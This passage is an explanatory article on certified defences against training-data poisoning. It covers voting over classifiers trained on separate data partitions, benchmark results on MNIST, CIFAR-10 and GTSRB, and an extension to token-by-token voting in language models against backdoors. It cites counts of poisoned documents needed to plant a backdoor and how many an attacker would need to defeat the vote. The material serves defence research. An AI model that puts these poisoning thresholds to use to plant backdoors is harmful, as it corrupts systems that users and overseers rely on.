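A hash of each item determines which part it belongs to, so adding a poisoned item changes one part and leaves all the others as they were. It can therefore change at most one vote. If it moves that vote from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. With $n_c$ votes for the winning answer $c$ on an input $x$, the result is safe against any

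$$\bar{\rho}(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or removals. (The $\mathbb{1}$ term deals with ties.) Suppose the bank trains 1,200 classifiers and 901 of them vote to reject an application, while 299 vote to approve it. An attacker who added 300 poisoned records could at most turn this into 601 against 599, and the answer would still be to reject.

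The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker chose the poisoned records, and it doesn't require anyone to find them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers inputs containing a trigger, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

The drawback is that each classifier is trained on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column of the table gives the number of inserted or removed training images at which half of the test images still have a correct and guaranteed answer.

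| Dataset | Training images | Classifiers | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough that a classifier can learn something from 20 examples. When the training data is split into 3,000 parts, the classifier trained on each part is right only half the time, but their combined vote is right 93.4% of the time. Photographs are harder, and the vote on them withstands only nine poisoned images and is wrong three times in ten. Using more classifiers reduces the number of poisoned images the vote can withstand and increases its error rate, because each classifier becomes too inaccurate to agree with the others.

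A second version of the method protects only against wrong labels, and performs much better. Every classifier learns from all the pictures, but each gets only a share of the labels. On CIFAR-10, this version withstood 392 changed labels with an accuracy of 89.0%. However, it assumes that the pictures are trustworthy, and an attacker who buys lapsed domains changes the pictures while leaving the captions alone.

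*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each sample in several classifiers according to a fixed plan. Better voting schemes may not add much more. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture in the title is true and the classifiers learn from as little data as possible. Larger improvements would then have to come from models that need fewer examples.

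### Voting on every word

A language model writes one token after another, each depending on the ones before it, rather than choosing from ten classes. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that this breaks the original guarantee, because a certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same. If an attacker changes the second, the certificate for the tenth no longer applies. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and answers 100 tokens long, there are also far too many possible answers to treat each as a class.

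A guarantee that no word will change can be stricter than the bank needs. If poisoning makes an assistant start a sentence with "To" instead of "You", the change doesn't matter. Ghitu and Wicker therefore separate *stability*, meaning that no token changes, from *validity*, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. They compute validity by finding the fewest votes an attacker would have to move to make the harmful token win.

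Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, and 60 choose A, 30 choose B and 10 choose a harmful token C. An attacker who changes 14 votes can't dislodge A, but one who changes 15 can bring B level with A at 45 each. The attacker must move 26 votes from A to C for C to win outright, which leaves A with 34, B with 30 and C with 36. The bank therefore gets almost twice as much protection against the harmful token as against any change in the output.

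Ghitu and Wicker use this method to give the first such guarantees for language models. They can certify an agent's choice of commands when an attacker has changed up to 0.5% of the training examples. In other tests, more than 90% of outputs stayed valid for at least 20 tokens against nine changed examples. Splitting the data also cut the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

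The method adds the most computation when the model is in use, because every model in the group has to run for every token. Ghitu and Wicker reduce the delay by training only part of each model separately, but that weakens the guarantee. The method also covers only the data that the bank splits up. If the bank splits a fine-tuning set and starts every model from the same pretrained weights, a backdoor in those weights can make all the models cast the same bad vote.

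Covering the pretraining data would require a separate pretraining run for every part of the corpus. To guarantee an answer against 250 planted documents, the bank needs at least 501 models, all giving the same answer. The 13-billion-weight model in the 250-document experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens. Split among 501 models, that is about 520 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per weight, this is enough for models with only 26 million weights, which would write very poor English. The largest corpus mentioned earlier, 11 trillion tokens, would support 501 models of about 1.1 billion weights each. The bank would then have to run about 550 billion weights in total to get answers only as good as those of much smaller models.

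But the guarantee is pessimistic, because it assumes that a single poisoned document gives the attacker full control of a model. In the 250-document experiment, 100 documents weren't enough to plant the backdoor. If each of the 501 small models also took more than 100 poisoned documents to backdoor, an attacker would have to plant over 25,000 to control a majority of them. A bigger corpus also helps the defender, who can divide it among more models, while the number of documents needed to poison each one stays roughly the same. Nobody seems to have tried this on a pretraining corpus, and 20 or 50 models would be a more realistic start than 501.
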